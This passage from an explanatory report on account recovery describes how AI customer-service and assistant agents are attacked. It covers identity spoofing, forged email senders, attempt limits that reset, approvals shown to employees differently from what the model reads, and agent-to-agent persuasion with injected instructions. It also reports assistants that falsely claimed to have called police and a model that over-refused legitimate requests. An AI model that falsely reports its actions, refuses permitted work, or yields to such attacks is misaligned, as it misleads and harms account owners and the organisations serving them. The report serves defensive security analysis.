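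The failure rate of 16.9 per cent is harder to interpret because it includes the control task, in which the customer is genuine. If each task had the same number of runs and the agents made no errors on the control, the rate for the two attacks would be 25.4 per cent. If some of the failures came from the control, the rate for the attacks was lower. A failure on the control might mean that the agent turned away a genuine customer, which would be a false reject rather than a successful attack.

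The number of runs is uncertain too. Running 14 models on 35 tasks five times each should give 2,450 runs without an active user and the same number with one, but Aleksandrov and colleagues report 1,960 in each condition. In any case, three tasks are too few to estimate how an agent would handle the variety of stories real callers tell.

In another part of the study, a smaller set of models that included none from OpenAI's GPT-5 family failed 5.4 per cent of the identity-spoofing runs with an active user, so the choice of model may explain much of the higher figure. However, in their own comparison, Aleksandrov and colleagues describe the GPT-5 models' increase on these tasks as small, which is hard to reconcile with so large a difference. They ran the GPT-5 models at the lowest reasoning setting available, so these models may have done worse than they would in ordinary use.

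In the smaller set, failures were concentrated in particular combinations of model and task. If every run had an independent 5.4 per cent chance of failure, about 24 per cent of groups of five runs would include at least one failure, but only 13 per cent did. Some agents repeatedly resisted a given story, while others repeatedly accepted it. As with lenient and strict help desks, an attacker gains much more by finding an agent that accepts a story than by repeating it to one that doesn't.

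The newest models in the study are from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer releases have replaced. Capability alone did not predict the results. Across all tasks with an active user, the rate was 8.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64.7 per cent for GPT-5. An organisation has to test the model it plans to use, because it can't assume that a newer or more capable one will more reliably carry out a check it is told to make.

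As a remedy, Aleksandrov and colleagues propose that software block refunds and account changes until verification is complete, whatever happens in the conversation. They did not test this. The block should bring unverified refunds close to zero by design, but an experiment could show whether it also stops more genuine customers.

### Checks that verify the wrong person

Enforced checks can fail when different parts of a system identify the requester differently. Security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found several examples in live customer-service agents over a few weekends, and companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards for them. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes these examples for Intigriti, a company that runs programmes in which firms pay outsiders to report security flaws. The article doesn't report how many agents withstood the attacks,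 so it can't show how common these faults are.

#### Sender identity

Some agents that answer email accepted the sender's address as proof of identity, although the address an email displays can be faked. They looked up the account that belonged to the displayed address and acted on it. In some cases the attacker also received the reply, which contained the customer's private details.

Mail systems can verify which domain sent a message, but this helps only if the agent uses the address that the mail system verified. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a case where the mail system approved one address and the agent opened the account linked to a different one. Requiring the customer to log in before the agent discusses an account would avoid the problem for ordinary questions, but a customer who needs account recovery can't log in.

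#### Attempt limits that reset

One agent emailed the owner a one-time passcode and stopped accepting guesses after several errors. But the limit was not tied to the account, so an attacker could reach the same account another way and get a new set of attempts. Automated phone lines sometimes kept their own count or started a new one with every call.

This matters most when the secret is short and doesn't change. In one documented case, the researchers took over an account by phone after repeatedly guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have 10,000 possible values. If all values are equally likely, a limit of three guesses per account leaves an attacker a 0.03 per cent chance of success. If the limit is three guesses per call, the attacker can keep calling back, which an automated caller can do cheaply.

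Counting an account's attempts across the website, the chat and the phone line would close this gap, but it would also make it easier for an outsider to lock the owner out on purpose.

#### Different readings of one address

In another case, the attacker verified their own email address but received someone else's data. One part of the system treated the address as the attacker's, while another treated the same text as a request for the victim's account. The agent had passed the text along without converting it to a standard form. Both parts followed reasonable rules, so testing them separately might not have revealed the fault.

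The Instagram flaw had a similar effect because that system also failed to tie the address in the conversation to the right account. One defence is to convert the verified identity into an internal account number immediately and attach that number to the session. Every later tool call uses that number, and the software ignores any other address or name that appears in the conversation. This prevents the model from switching to another customer's account, whether by mistake or at a caller's request.

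#### Human approval

Some organisations have an employee approve sensitive actions before the agent carries them out. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that this safeguard can fail because a message, such as an email, can show the employee a routine request while the model reads different text. The employee then approves something that looks harmless. To make the approval useful, the organisation has to show the employee the exact action the agent is about to take, including the account it will change and the address or device it will add.

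## When an AI agent contacts another AI agent

A bank that lets an AI system handle recovery requests will sooner or later have another AI system on the line. Some of these callers will be working for the account's owner and others for an attacker. To treat them correctly, the bank needs three things:

- Authentication establishes who is making a request.
- Authorisation decides whether that requester may take a particular action.
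- Delegation is the owner's permission for someone else to act, for a stated purpose and usually until a stated date.

An AI agent can prove its identity and still have no right to access an account. Authentication is nearly sufficient when owners call for themselves, because they may do almost anything with their own accounts.

Suppose the woman who lost her phone has an AI assistant on her laptop and lets it make calls in a copy of her voice. Last month she cancelled a different assistant, but it is still working through an old list of errands. On the same afternoon, both assistants and an attacker's agent phone her bank in her voice to ask it to register a new phone.

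| Caller | Who is it? | Does the owner let it act? | May it register a phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | Software she uses | Yes, until the end of the year | Only if her permission covers this and the bank allows it |
| Cancelled assistant | Software she used to use | Not since last month | No |
| Attacker's agent | Software she has never used | No | No |

Speaker verification and spoof detection would give much the same results for an account owner's current assistant, an assistant she has cancelled, and an attacker's agent. Knowledge questions wouldn't tell them apart either, because the cancelled assistant still has the birth date and account number she gave it, and the attacker has them from a leak. If the bank could reliably identify the software, it could turn away the attacker's agent, but to turn away the cancelled assistant it would also need an up-to-date record of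 what the owner allows.

### AI callers and AI responders in late 2026

By November 2026, several consumer AI agents could phone businesses. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's agent can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that it handles customer service inquiries for paying users in the United States, and that Google's Gemini makes similar calls from some Pixel phones. A rival agent, Grok Bot, also negotiates bills, according to *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (PYMNTS, 2026). Grok Bot calls from temporary phone numbers, so a bank or carrier can't match the number to the one on file.

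None of these reports mentions account recovery, but a company that discusses a customer's bill normally has to verify the caller first.

Some calling services ask the user to approve each call. AI Rudder's CALL-E dials only after the user has approved the exact plan, according to the company's press release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026). Another service, Hai Call, also tells the business that it is an AI and never pretends to be the user, according to *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026). These steps protect the user from unwanted calls, but they don't help the bank, which has only the caller's word that the user approved the call.

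The caller may be a person rather than software. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that human workers in a call centre made some of Muse's test calls in September 2026. An owner who gives an assistant her account details for a call could therefore be giving them to a stranger.

Banks have mostly responded to agents by restricting or blocking them. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, cites unnamed people who say that major US banks have detected unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their passwords, against most banks' rules. Some banks have also tracked agents that contacted call centres. One executive told Mills that it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting agents, and Morgan Stanley had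 begun to block them, though its spokesperson said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog. Regulators are reportedly examining such policies (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). A bank that doesn't bear the losses caused by agents has less reason to build a good way of checking an agent's permission.

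Refusing every agent could also shut out people who can't speak or can't cope with a long phone menu, since an assistant may be their only practical way to use the phone route. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether British equality law might treat a call by an assistant as a reasonable adjustment, meaning a change that a service must make for a disabled person. No court ruling on this appears to be public.

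Less public information is available about responders. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026) describes a July launch aimed at companies that want AI agents for customer support. It is unclear how many banks or carriers let such an agent change a registered phone or move a number. The best-documented AI tool with comparable power is the one behind the Instagram takeovers.

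AI-to-AI service calls probably happen already, since callers and companies both use agents. An account takeover with AI on both sides is harder to document. Even in the Instagram case, public reports describe people typing the requests. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, predicts that agents will become the main victims of hacking, but the article notes that many recent incidents involved agents acting in unintended ways rather than hacking each other.

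### How often agents give in to other agents

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested in a simulation whether one language model could persuade another to harm its user. The target was a personal assistant with access to simulated apps for payments, shopping, work and messaging. The attacker, always OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could only send messages and posed as, for example, the user's mother. An attack succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorised transfer or gave away sensitive information. Software checked this from the record of the assistant's actions.

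The researchers wrote 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English with advice from anti-fraud specialists. They ran each task with ordinary conversation, then again with injected instructions, which are commands in the attacker's messages for the model to ignore its rules. The table shows attack success rates for four of the 11 models, along with two attempts to improve them.

| Assistant's model | Chinese | English | Chinese, injected | English, injected |
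|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested | 42.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 15.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 41.3% | 51.3% | 53.1% |

Across all 11 models, the average rate for ordinary conversation in Chinese was 53.9 per cent. On average, the assistants verified about 14.5 per cent of the attacker's claims that they could have verified, and no model verified more than 31.6 per cent.

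Some assistants also falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims across the Chinese tasks. Adding safety instructions to another model, GLM-5, cut its attack success rate from 61.8 to 36.9 per cent but raised the number of these claims from 187 to 221. A responder might also falsely claim to have verified a caller, but an enforced check would still block the change.

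He and colleagues conclude that the main defence is being able to contact someone to check a story, because attacks succeeded much more often on tasks where the assistant couldn't do so. However, the attacker in those tasks also knew far more about the user and followed a longer plan. Because the study changed all three conditions at once, it can't show how much of the increase came from the assistant's inability to check. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the assistant's call and confirmed the story, as allegedly happened to the chairman of Fideuram.

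These rates don't predict how often a bank's responder would restore an account to an impostor. In the study, the target worked for the account owner, not the bank, and the attacker mostly tried to get money. The conversations were in text, and the simulated apps had no two-factor authentication or delayed payments. The results are more relevant to delegated callers. If an attacker persuades an owner's assistant to act, the assistant may contact the bank with valid permission.

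### Spotting deception one message at a time

A responder might do better if its only job were to notice that something is wrong. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) showed five language models 300 written conversations about renting a home, 240 of them fraudulent. Each model saw a conversation in up to five stages. At every stage it chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the part of the deal that seemed false. The researchers counted any choice except "continue" as an intervention.

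| Model | Intervened in a scam | Intervened and named the right fault | Intervened in an honest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

Llama intervened more often in honest cases than in scams, so its warnings were misleading. Claude did very well, and all its interventions in scams came before the request that would have harmed the renter.

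As with spoof detectors, false alarms could still outnumber the impostors caught. If 1 per cent of 10,000 recovery requests were fraudulent, a responder with Claude's error rates would stop about 96 of the 100 impostors but also interrupt about 165 honest owners. Claude intervened in one of only 60 honest test conversations, so its true false-alarm rate could be several times higher or close to zero.

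One type of scam resembles the case of the cancelled assistant. The contact may be a real person in a real job but has no control over the property. Claude intervened in 51 of 60 such cases but named the right fault in only 16, while GPT-4o intervened in 15 and named it in none. Naming the wrong fault could matter in account recovery, because a responder that doubts the cancelled assistant's identity might ask for more proof of identity. The assistant could supply that proof even though its permission has ended.

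This setting is also quite different from a bank's phone line. The models monitored a conversation and gave advice, but had no account to change. Xu and colleagues fixed every message in advance, so the scammer couldn't respond to a warning with a more convincing story, as an attacker's agent could.

### Why the call can't settle permission

The case for checking permission somewhere other than the conversation rests on three premises:

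1. An attacker's agent can say anything that the owner's agent can say.
2. A copy of the owner's voice adds no proof.
3. A caller can sometimes persuade a responder that is free to use its own judgement.

Each of them faces a serious objection.

#### What the caller says

Banks can check how a caller behaves as well as what they say, including how quickly they answer, which number they call from and whether the request fits the customer's habits. These checks can help because an attacker who knows every fact in the customer's file may still behave differently from the customer.

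Speech patterns are less useful for identifying an attacker when the honest caller is also software. An AI assistant pauses and phrases its answers in much the same way for every customer, and an attacker may be able to subscribe to the same service. Temporary phone numbers remove another clue. Records outside the call, such as the history of a number or device, remain useful.

The premise is also too broad if it includes fresh secrets, because an attacker's agent can't read out a one-time passcode it has never received. The passcode is good evidence because software checks it against a record, but only as long as nobody passes it on. A passcode also wouldn't stop the cancelled assistant if that assistant could still read the owner's email.

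#### How the caller sounds

A voice match is some evidence of identity when the caller might be a person, because it excludes attackers who have no recording of the owner. It proves less once the responder knows that the caller is an AI agent, and can even count against the caller.

A voice that anyone can copy can't show who gave an agent permission, and a match with the owner's voice can even be evidence against permission. As an invented example, suppose 5 per cent of the agents that owners send speak in the owner's voice, because most use a stock voice, while 60 per cent of attackers' agents do. Hearing the owner's voice then cuts the odds that the agent has permission to a twelfth of what they were. If owners' agents used the owner's voice as often as attackers' agents do, a match would not change the odds.

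#### How well the responder judges

Better models and training help. Training more than halved the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B in He and colleagues' study, and safety instructions reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 to one in 160 Chinese tasks. If this progress continues, responders may soon be too hard to persuade for the weakness to matter.

The same safety instructions were much less effective in English, and injected instructions raised the rate again, to 45 per cent in Chinese and 70.6 per cent in English. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 with the safety instructions also refused 55 per cent of legitimate requests, so part of its safety came from refusing too much. The trained version of Qwen3-8B refused only 5 per cent but was still far easier to deceive. If one attempt in 160 succeeds, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 47 per cent chance of succeeding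 at least once.

Even a responder with perfect judgment couldn't tell from the conversation whether the owner withdrew her permission yesterday. Training can't fix this, since the conversation doesn't contain that information. This limit is a better reason for an outside check than the persuasion experiments are, because it doesn't depend on how well today's models perform.

#### What monitoring can catch later

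A bank might accept some wrong decisions and rely on fraud monitoring to catch the resulting fraud. Banks already do this with card payments, where a strict check on every purchase would cost more than the fraud it prevented. Monitoring also works without cooperation from the companies that make agents.

Monitoring protects payments better than it protects access. After a wrongful recovery, the attacker's phone is the registered one, so the bank may send its fraud warnings there. Monitoring also has to tell whether the owner wants an unusual action, and Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's actions. It is a useful second defence, but it assesses how risky an action is rather than whether the owner permitted it.

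An AI responder can still explain the procedure, collect details and stop a request that seems wrong. The organisation can let the responder block a change on its own judgement, but not approve one, so persuading it isn't enough to change the account. The remaining drawback is that the responder may wrongly stop honest callers, who need another recovery route.

### A permission that software can check

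When a customer gives an AI agent her password, the bank's records show only that she logged in. She can't limit what the agent does, and she has to change the password to stop it. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards organisation for online identity, published a white paper on this problem. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) explains the foundation's proposed remedy, which is to give the agent its own credential showing that it may act on the user's behalf. The records can then show both who gave permission and which agent used it.

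The white paper recommends building on OAuth 2.0, as The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity* reports. Websites and apps have used this protocol for years to share limited access without sharing passwords. A bank could apply it to an assistant like this:

1. The assistant sends the owner to the bank's own website, where she logs in.
2. The bank lists what the assistant wants to do, and she approves all or part of the list.
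3. The bank gives the assistant a token, a code that stands for her permission. The assistant never receives her password.
4. The assistant sends the token with every request. The bank's software checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that it covers the action.
5. If she withdraws her permission, the bank's software stops accepting the token.

Whatever voices the agents used, the current assistant could then do what she approved, the cancelled assistant's token would no longer work, and the attacker's agent would have no token.

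Anyone who steals a simple token can use it, so a safer system also requires the agent to prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key. If tokens last an hour and the software checks only the expiry time, an assistant can keep acting for up to an hour after its access is withdrawn. Checking a central record for every request avoids this delay but makes the bank depend on the record being available.

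IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, takes a similar approach. The user delegates authority to the agent, and the service uses the user's identity to decide what to allow and to keep an audit trail. The draft combines existing standards, including OAuth. It had not become a standard as of March 2026. The OpenID Foundation has warned that without shared rules, agents won't be able to work securely across different companies.

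Passkeys, which the FIDO Alliance promotes, are also in use. A passkey can show that the owner herself approved an assistant at step 2, but it doesn't record what the assistant may do or for how long.

Banks already use a limited form of delegation. Mills reports that they give budgeting apps such as Quicken read-only access, and that most have authorised the same for AI agents or are moving towards it. Read-only access doesn't let an agent recover an account, so permission for an agent to change a registered phone is still mostly a proposal.

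A phone call adds another difficulty, because OAuth assumes that two computer systems exchange data directly, and a call carries only sound. The assistant could read out a reference number, but anyone who learned the number could repeat it. It would be safer for the assistant to discuss the request on the call and present the token over a separate internet connection. If both sides are software, they may as well use only the internet connection.

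### When the owner has lost the means to give permission

Delegation is hardest to arrange when someone needs to recover an account. The woman on the train could ordinarily approve an assistant with her banking app or a passkey on her phone, but she no longer has the phone. If her laptop is still logged in to the bank, she can give permission from there. If none of her devices is logged in, she would have to recover the account herself before an assistant could act on it.

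She could instead have given an assistant lasting permission to recover her bank account before she lost anything. The assistant would then be another recovery route, and the bank account would be only as secure as the assistant. An attacker who persuaded the assistant, or took over her account with the company that runs it, could get into her bank account with a valid token. GPT-6 resisted persuasion best of the unmodified models in the Chinese tasks, but persuasion still worked 16.9 per cent of the time, which would make it a very weak recovery route.

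Giving the assistant narrower permission avoids most of this danger. It could report the phone lost, block a card, book a branch appointment or start a recovery that only the owner can finish. NIST sets a lower standard of proof for reporting a loss, which suits an agent too because the bank can reverse a mistaken block. The bank should require proof from the owner before registering a new phone, even when the assistant's permission is genuine.

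## Recovery by keys, codes, trusted contacts and identity documents

Before a bank registers a new phone, it needs proof of identity that an attacker can't look up or imitate, and that a responder can't be talked into skipping. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* list four ways to get this proof, and they don't include knowledge questions or matching the owner's voice.

### NIST's recovery rules

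NIST recognises these methods:

- Saved recovery codes: the organisation gives the owner a long random code in advance, and the owner keeps it offline, for example on paper.
- Issued recovery codes: the organisation sends a short code to an address on file when someone asks for recovery.
- Recovery contacts: the owner names a trusted person in advance, who receives a code and passes it on.
- Repeated identity proofing: the organisation checks the person's identity again, much as it did when the account was opened.

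An organisation must support at least one of these recovery methods. It may add a method of its own, such as a help-desk call, but it must base that choice on a risk analysis and document it.

The number of proofs depends on the strongest login the account allows.

| Strongest login | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| One kind of proof | One code: saved, issued or sent to a contact |
| Two kinds of proof | Two codes from different methods, or one code plus a login method that still works, or repeated identity proofing |
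| Two kinds, including a key that software can't copy | The same, unless the owner first proved their identity in person at NIST's highest level. The organisation must then compare a biometric with the one it took that day |

Suppose the woman who left her phone on the train logs in to her bank with a password and her phone, and the bank follows these rules. She could recover her account with a code she saved on paper and one sent to her email address. A texted code and an emailed code would not be enough, because both are issued codes. This restriction protects her from an attacker who steals her phone number, uses it to get into her mailbox and collects both codes.

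The rules give less protection if the attacker also has the account holder's password. NIST counts a password as a login method, so a stolen password and a texted code would together satisfy the requirement.

Every recovery must also trigger a notice to the owner. The organisation has to support at least two notice addresses per account and send the notice to all of them, with instructions for anyone who didn't make the request. It can normally leave out postal addresses, but it must also send a letter if the only non-postal address on file is the one that received the recovery code. Otherwise an attacker who controlled that address would receive both the code and the only warning. A letter takes days to arrive, so it helps most when the organisation also delays risky changes.

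These rules bind US federal agencies, though not their national security systems. Popular websites don't have to follow them and often fall short. Rao and Sonkeri found at least one weakness in recovery at all 22 sites they tested. Some sites asked for no second proof. They also list reset codes that work for a week as a bad practice, while NIST allows 24 hours for a code sent by email.

### Codes sent to an address on file

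NIST requires issued recovery codes to have at least six random digits and requires a limit on guesses. Six digits give a million possible codes, so an attacker allowed 100 guesses would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the right one. A code expires after 10 minutes if sent by text or voice call, and after 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States.

An attacker with leaked data and a cloned voice may know the phone number or email address that receives a recovery code, but doesn't control it. To get the code, they would have to take over the number or mailbox, or trick the owner into reading the code out. NIST classes codes sent over the phone network as a "restricted" way to log in. Organisations that use them must warn people about the risks, offer an alternative and plan for a time when such codes are no longer acceptable. NIST's recovery rules still allow them.

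The method also fails if nobody confirmed that the address belongs to the owner. Rao and Sonkeri give the example of a user who mistypes an email address when signing up. Whoever has the mistyped address can then recover the account.

### Google's 2019 study of login challenges

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) reports Google's measurements of how often codes and other checks stop real attackers. Google imposes these extra checks when a login or recovery attempt looks suspicious. The attack data, from February to May 2018, covered 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to attackers who had phished passwords in bulk and 453 to attackers who targeted particular people.

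The table shows the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass. The last column shows how often genuine owners in a separate sample passed the same check during account recovery. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Check | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Owners who passed in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Both of two | – |
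| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Code by text | 100% | 96% | 76% | 42% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – | 22% |
| Security question | – | 93% | – | 22% |
| Date the account was created | – | 91% | 100% | 13% |
| Stating the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% | 61% |
| Printed backup code | – | – | – | 7% |

Phone prompts did better than texted codes, perhaps because a prompt shows the device and location of the person trying to log in, which can alert the owner. Doerfler and colleagues also suggest that some attackers may have persuaded carriers to hand over the victim's number, which would not help them get past a prompt.

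Blocking 76 per cent of targeted attacks is less reassuring when the attacker can try again. If three attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 56 per cent. With phone prompts, that chance would be 27 per cent.

Security keys blocked every attack in the study, but the sample was very small. The error margins of 25 percentage points for bots and 28 for phishing correspond to roughly 15 and 12 cases. The keys' design is a better reason to trust them, because a key registered with one website won't produce a valid login for a fake one.

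The good results for security questions are misleading. Phishers often failed because they had received wrong answers from their victims, and owners passed only 22 per cent of these challenges during recovery. Asking for the account's creation date stopped 91 per cent of phishing attempts, but it would also have stopped most owners.

#### Why a login study says little about recovery

Most of these attackers were trying to log in with a password they already had, while a person who asks for recovery usually claims to have lost theirs. Account owners are also more likely to have a working phone when they log in than when they ask for recovery. Even so, Google (2019) reports that 38 per cent of users in one experiment didn't have access to their phone when challenged.

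Software ran all the checks in the study, and nobody talked to a responder or used a cloned voice. Bots may have looked easier to stop than they were, because some may have been testing stolen passwords without trying to pass the challenge. Attackers who failed one check also couldn't move on to a weaker kind, but carrier staff let the Princeton team's callers do that.

Google treats recovery differently from login. It may ask for several proofs in succession, and it blocks requests from devices or networks that it considers high-risk. *There's More Than Just Login Protection* reports that Amazon and LinkedIn also adjust recovery to the apparent risk. Such a system may ask for an additional proof or block the request, and an owner who has lost a phone and borrowed a stranger's laptop is likely to look risky too.

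The figures for account owners are more direct evidence because they come from real recovery attempts, and they include everyone who skipped a challenge or gave up. Among people who entered a code, 92 per cent got a texted code right and 87 per cent an emailed one, so the main difficulty was getting to the phone or mailbox. About half of recovery sessions succeeded, but about 94 per cent of users got in within a week. Google drew this sample from familiar devices and networks, so people who had lost all their devices probably did worse.

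### A second passkey or security key

An owner with a spare key may never need account recovery. NIST tells organisations to let owners register several login methods and to encourage them to keep at least two.

When a customer registers a passkey or security key with her bank, her device creates two linked numbers. It stores one as a secret and sends the other to the bank. To log in, she unlocks the device, which uses the secret number to sign a random message from the bank. The bank checks the signature with the other number. An attacker who has only her birth date and a copy of her voice cannot produce the signature.

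If a bank customer loses her phone but has a security key at home, she can log in from her laptop, remove the lost phone and register its replacement without bank staff having to judge whether her voice is genuine.

Spare keys also reduce the number of recovery requests, which makes it easier to check each one carefully. Suppose 5,000 of a bank's customers lose their phone in a year, and 2 per cent of those with a spare key can't find it. If everyone had a spare, only 100 customers would need recovery, and the bank might be able to see each of them in a branch. If one customer in five had a spare, 4,020 would need recovery.

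Cost may be one reason people don't have a spare security key. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2025) gives a price of $30 to more than $100 per key. Websites have also done little to encourage people to keep a spare. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the help pages of 1,303 websites with two-factor authentication. Of these, 179 accepted hardware keys at login, but none listed them as a way to recover an account.

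A spare key doesn't help if the owner keeps it in the same bag as the phone and loses the bag. An attacker who briefly gets into the account can also register their own key, so NIST requires a notice whenever someone adds a login method. And a key won't protect the account if an attacker can persuade whoever handles recovery requests to replace it, as Clorox alleges happened with its employees' two-factor authentication.

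#### Passkeys that sync between devices

Apple, Google and independent password managers can now copy many passkeys to the owner's other devices through an online account. A customer whose phone is gone may find the passkey on her laptop, or download it to a new phone after signing in to that account.

This makes the security of the bank's passkey depend on another company's account recovery. Write A for access to the syncing account, N for an additional secret such as a PIN, and K for the bank's passkey:

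- If the syncing account is enough: A gives K.
- If the provider also requires the secret: A and N together give K.

When passkeys sync through an account, an attacker who recovers that account with a stolen phone number also gets the victim's passkey for the bank. They don't need to deceive the bank, because its software receives a valid signature.

Büttner and Gruschka found that some providers protect stored passkeys separately from the account, while others do not. Google asks for the PIN for its password manager or the screen lock of an Android device that already has the passkeys. Some other providers require only a master password, which opens both the account and the stored passkeys.

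Syncing passkeys helps the owner get back in only if another device has a copy or the owner can still open the syncing account. A forgotten master password may make the passkeys unrecoverable. For this reason, Büttner and Gruschka rate synced passkeys as only a partial solution to loss. Their comparison applies a published list of 25 criteria and relies on their own judgement, so it doesn't show how often real users regain access.

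Some providers also let owners share passkeys with other people. An attacker could try to trick an owner into sharing one, and the owner couldn't be sure of taking it back because the attacker might have copied it. NIST doesn't accept synced passkeys at its highest level of login security because software can copy them.

### Saved recovery codes

A saved code is much harder to guess than a texted one. NIST requires saved codes to have at least 64 random bits, which gives about 18 billion billion possibilities. At a million guesses a second, finding the right code would take about 290,000 years on average.

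The organisation stores only a hash of the code, a scrambled version that lets software check the code but is impractical to reverse. So a responder can't read the code out as a hint, as some carrier staff did with customers' addresses. After each use, the organisation cancels the code and gives the owner a new one.

Leaked personal data and a voice clone don't help an attacker find a recovery code kept on paper in the owner's desk, but the attacker could still phone the owner, pose as the bank and ask for the code. A thief who has both the phone and its passcode may be able to use recovery codes against the owner. *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues, 2024) mentions reports of iPhone thieves who set or changed the recovery code to take over the owner's Apple account.

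The main weakness of printed codes is that people can't find them. In Doerfler and colleagues' study, owners recovering their accounts passed only 7 per cent (±6 percentage points) of challenges that asked for a printed code. People who used two-factor authentication and were just logging in passed 48 per cent.

People take better care of recovery codes when they know how much they need them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 281 users of Tuta, an email service that encrypts messages so that even its staff can't read or restore them. Of the 229 who knew about Tuta's recovery code, 34 per cent kept it in a password manager, 14 per cent had written it down and 11 per cent had printed it. Forty-five per cent said they could get to it immediately. Only 15 per cent mentioned storing it in more than one place or by more than one method.

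In a study that recruited participants through Tuta's newsletter, 29 had tried to recover their account, and 20 of them had succeeded. Fifteen of the 29 had used a recovery code. The true success rate is probably lower, because people who had lost their accounts for good might not have received the newsletter.

Keeping the code in a password manager is convenient, but if the password manager was on the lost phone and logging in to it elsewhere requires that phone, the owner can't reach the code. A paper copy at home avoids this problem.

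### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact can recognise the owner in ways that a bank can't. Under NIST's rules, the organisation sends a code to the contact, who passes it to the owner. The code may stay valid for an additional 24 hours to give them time to reach each other. Owners must be able to view and change their list of contacts, since they may no longer trust a former partner or business associate. NIST also recommends a yearly reminder.

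Apple introduced recovery contacts in 2021. The contact's device produces a short code, which the contact gives to the owner. Google launched its own version in October 2025, in which the owner's screen shows a number and the contact selects the matching number on their own device. The contact doesn't get access to the owner's account in either version.

An attacker with leaked data and a cloned voice would lack the recovery code, but could phone the trusted contact and ask for it. The clone would help because the contact knows the owner's voice, and listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues usually accepted a clone as the person it copied. Calling from the owner's stolen phone number would make the request more convincing.

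Meeting in person is a much stronger check because the contact can see the owner as well as hear them. If they can't meet, the organisation can require two contacts, though this also locks more owners out of their accounts.

Research on trusted contacts is limited and mostly old. Amft and colleagues describe a 2009 laboratory study in which 17 of 19 participants regained access with help from contacts they had chosen. Some participants forgot whom they had chosen. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which most participants found backup codes easier to use but considered trusted contacts more secure. They also cite a 2014 attack on Facebook's Trusted Friends feature. None of these studies tested how contacts respond to a cloned voice.

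### Identity documents and face checks

An organisation that checked a customer's identity when she opened her account can check it again. In a typical remote check, she photographs her passport and takes a video of her face. Software or an employee checks the passport and compares her face with the passport photo and her details with the account. If the organisation kept a good enough copy of the original document or a biometric sample, NIST lets it repeat only the step that links her to that evidence.

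Checking identity documents suits someone who has lost every device and code. It is the only one of the four methods that NIST accepts alone for an ordinary account with two-factor authentication, so a mistake in the check can give an attacker the whole account.

An attacker who has only personal facts and a cloned voice lacks the owner's passport and face, but a leak may include a scan of the passport, and her photos may be online. Software can use such photos to make a deepfake, a synthetic video that looks like her. The attacker might show the deepfake to the camera on another screen, or replace the camera's signal with it before the signal reaches the organisation. A detector that looks for the edges or glare of a screen could catch the first method but not the second, because the second doesn't put a screen in front of the camera.

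Like a voice check, a face check that reliably rejects ordinary strangers may still accept a deliberate copy. Asking the person to turn their head may not stop a deepfake that moves in real time. The organisation can try to confirm that the video came directly from a genuine camera, but this is difficult on a borrowed phone. An employee watching the video can also be fooled, as in the Arup fraud, where an employee trusted deepfakes of colleagues on a video call.

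A branch visit prevents attackers from tampering with the video, but staff can still miss a forged document, as in the SEC case. Customers who live far from a branch or have no valid document may be unable to use this route.

Some websites ask for documents even when they have little to compare them with. In Amft and colleagues' hands-on tests, 13 of 71 websites demanded identifying documents, such as a government ID or a bank receipt. The researchers refused and lost those accounts, so the demand can lock out an owner who wants privacy. They did not test whether a forged document would have worked.

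### What happens when the second factor is gone

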